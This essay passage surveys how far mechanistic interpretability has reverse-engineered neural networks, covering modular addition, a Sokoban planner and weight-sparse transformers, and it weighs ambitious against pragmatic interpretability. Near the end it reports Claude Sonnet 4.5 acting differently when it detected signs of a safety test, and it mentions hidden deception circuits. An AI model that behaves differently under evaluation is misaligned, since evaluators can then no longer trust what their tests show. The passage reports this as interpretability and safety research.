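The best-known reverse-engineered network is much larger. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, with about 66,000 in attention and 131,000 in the MLP.

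The network adds by rotating, like a clock hand. On a 12-hour clock, moving nine hours and then five more leads to 2, the remainder of 14. The network converts each number a into the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two inputs with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer c by

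cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. With k = 1, however, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. The network therefore adds the results for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing neurons with formulas. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Substituting the formulas raised the network's loss, its measure of prediction error, by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output hurt performance, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

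The paper describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which seems fair, but it is less clear that the whole network has been. The substitution left 79 neurons in place, and the five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the logits. Performance improves when the remaining 5% is removed, which suggests that it is noise or leftover memorisation, but a complete account of this network would still have to predict its effects. The task is also unusually convenient because it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one, which is impossible for Othello.

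The explanation also doesn't automatically carry over to other networks that do the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), later researchers found networks that do modular addition with a different algorithm, which they named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm, and others that run several algorithms in parallel.

Published explanations of this kind can also turn out to be incomplete. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to group operations, a broad class of rules for combining two elements that includes modular addition. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2024 paper argued that the 2023 explanation was incomplete and offered another. They report that a 2025 paper then showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed one that covers the two. All three teams studied small networks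 with exactly defined tasks.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

One of the most thorough accounts of a game-playing network concerns one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the weights to find how the network builds this plan.

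The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each action. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction. If the "box moves right" channel is strongly active on a square, the plan includes pushing a box right from there. Researchers can therefore read the plan without a probe.

The plan develops in four ways:

- Weights that read the picture of the puzzle start short stretches of path at boxes and targets.
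- Other weights extend each stretch by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
- Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

To test the last mechanism, the researchers built a puzzle with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. The network normally settles on one within a few steps. When they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

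The explanation also predicted how to make the network solve larger puzzles. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 puzzles, and its paths faded on larger ones. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. Nobody has yet used an explanation of Othello-GPT's mechanism to extend what that network can do.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have only partly reverse-engineered the network. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that carry paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, but erasing the memory of the other 37 still cut it by 10.5%. They did not run a substitute built only from the parts they understood, or estimate from the weights how many puzzles the network solves.

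The network is also smaller than Othello-GPT. Each layer computes four sets of values from three main 32-channel inputs, using patterns of 3 × 3 squares, which gives

3 × 4 × 32 × (3 × 32) × 9 = 331,776

weights. This omits the parts that read the picture, some pooling connections and the output layers. But the last layer holds only 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers, so even an output stage with 1,000 neurons would add just 3.2 million weights.

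Its design makes it easier to explain than its size suggests. It applies the same weights to every square at every repetition, so one description of how a path grows covers the whole puzzle. Othello-GPT has separate neurons for the same pattern in different places, and each may need its own description.

### Circuits for chosen tasks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the networks themselves easier to understand. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so there is less to trace.

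They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could, fixing the removed parts at their average activations, until they had the smallest circuit that still did the task well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks of similar ability. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

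In one task, the model has to close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit as drawn has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, where the average falls, and the full model did fail on them. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This strongly supports the explanation, because the predicted errors occurred outside the examples used to find the circuit.

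These explanations cover individual behaviours, not a whole network. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. The others presumably serve other purposes, and some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), says that large parts of the models' computation "remain uninterpreted".

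### Is Othello-GPT the upper limit?

The table lists these networks alongside the game models. The parameter counts for modular addition, Sokoban and 6 × 6 Othello were calculated from the published dimensions.

| Network | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of two numbers | 10 | Understood, by ARC's account |
| Second largest of three | 32 | More or less understood, by ARC's account |
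| Second largest of ten | 432 | Not understood as of January 2026 |
| Modular addition | about 227,000 | Algorithm identified and tested by replacement; 79 of 512 neurons not closely fitted |
| Sokoban | at least 330,000 | Main planning mechanism traced; 21 of 96 channels unlabelled |
| 6 × 6 Othello | about 1.2 million | Many readable features in the first layer, few in the last; no complete circuit |
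| Othello-GPT | 25.3 million | Many neurons described; flips and the last layer mostly unexplained |
| Weight-sparse transformers | up to tens of millions that are not zero | Three circuits for chosen tasks interpreted by hand |
| Leela versions | about 95 to 191 million | Evidence of look-ahead and diagrams for single moves; no rule for move choice |

Othello-GPT does not hold the record for complete reverse-engineering by either criterion. The largest network to pass ARC's test has 32 parameters, and Othello-GPT is almost 800,000 times larger. By the looser criterion of replacement, there is a close to complete account of a modular addition network about a hundredth of Othello-GPT's size.

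The more defensible claim is that Othello-GPT is roughly the largest network that researchers have seriously *attempted* to explain in full. Several groups have looked for rules that hold across all games, studying how the network computes the board and how it finds legal moves. But they did not share a plan to cover every component. The study that replaced neurons with decision trees, for example, left out the attention heads and the last layer.

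How large a network people have tried to reverse-engineer completely depends on what counts as an attempt. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* trained readable substitutes for every attention and MLP layer of a Leela network several times the size of Othello-GPT. If decomposing every layer counts, the limit is that network. However, each of the paper's explanations covers only one move in one position. Taufeeque and colleagues make the same distinction for work on large language models, where many explanations hold only for a single prompt, whereas an account of the weights applies to every input. If an attempt must seek an account that applies to every input, Othello-GPT is the largest case in the table. This is a rough judgement about the published research, not a measured limit.

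Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Researchers have a better explanation of a 227,000-parameter network that does modular addition than of a 432-parameter network that finds the second largest of ten numbers. This is partly because ARC applies a stricter test to the smaller network. But modular addition also has a regular structure that repeats throughout the larger network, and nobody has found an equally simple description of what the smaller one does.

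### Must full understanding come first?

ARC failed to fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Large language models can easily do the tasks in ARC's collection, so ARC considers full understanding of these tiny networks "practically a prerequisite" for full understanding of a language model. It concludes that researchers should be able to easily explain networks with a few hundred parameters before they expect to explain networks with billions. ARC thinks the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much into partly understanding very complex ones.

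The argument is a convincing check on claims of completeness, because a method that can't account for 432 parameters is unlikely to account fully for 25 million. It is less convincing as a claim that researchers must explain small networks first, because small networks tend to use each neuron for several purposes, which may make them harder to explain than larger ones. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they made the model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, it became more capable and its circuits became simpler.

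Others question whether full understanding is the right goal. Barez and colleagues call this position pragmatic interpretability and trace it to a 2025 statement by Nanda and others. Its supporters want researchers to choose problems that matter for the safety of future systems, find versions they can test on today's models, and use whatever method works, including methods that never look inside the model. In one example, researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. They identified a direction in its activations that reduced this effect, and could then observe the model's behaviour with the effect reduced, without needing to know how the model recognises a test.

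Supporters of the opposing position, ambitious interpretability, argue that partial understanding can't rule out failures hidden in the unexplained part. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Gao, who also led the work on weight-sparse transformers. Gao proposes starting with loose measures of success, such as whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and tightening them as methods improve. Gao and colleagues don't expect the weight-sparse method to explain the most capable systems in full, because their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also accept that the most capable systems may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

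Pragmatists and ARC differ most over what an explanation should let people rely on. Pragmatists consider an intervention useful if it works reliably in tests. For example, adding a direction changed Othello-GPT's moves before anyone knew how the later layers used the board. ARC wants to learn things that tests would miss. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will probably find nothing, but an estimate from the weights might still reveal the risk. ARC has done this on a small scale, deriving an error rate of 1 in 13,000 from ten weights, but it has no comparable method for networks large enough to be dangerous.

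Barez and colleagues recommend ambitious work for anyone who wants to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour, and pragmatic work for safety measures that people need soon. They warn that waiting for complete understanding could delay useful safeguards, and that a partial explanation can create false confidence. If researchers have examined 30% of a model's computation and found no circuit for deception, the circuit may be in the other 70%. A similar but harmless case occurred with Leela, where researchers traced look-ahead that supported the right move, but the last layers often favoured another.

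They advise stating how much of a network an analysis covered and limiting the conclusion to that part. For example, a researcher could report finding no deception circuit among the most influential tenth of the components, but could not conclude that none exists. They would combine the analysis with behavioural tests and other safeguards. They think the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.
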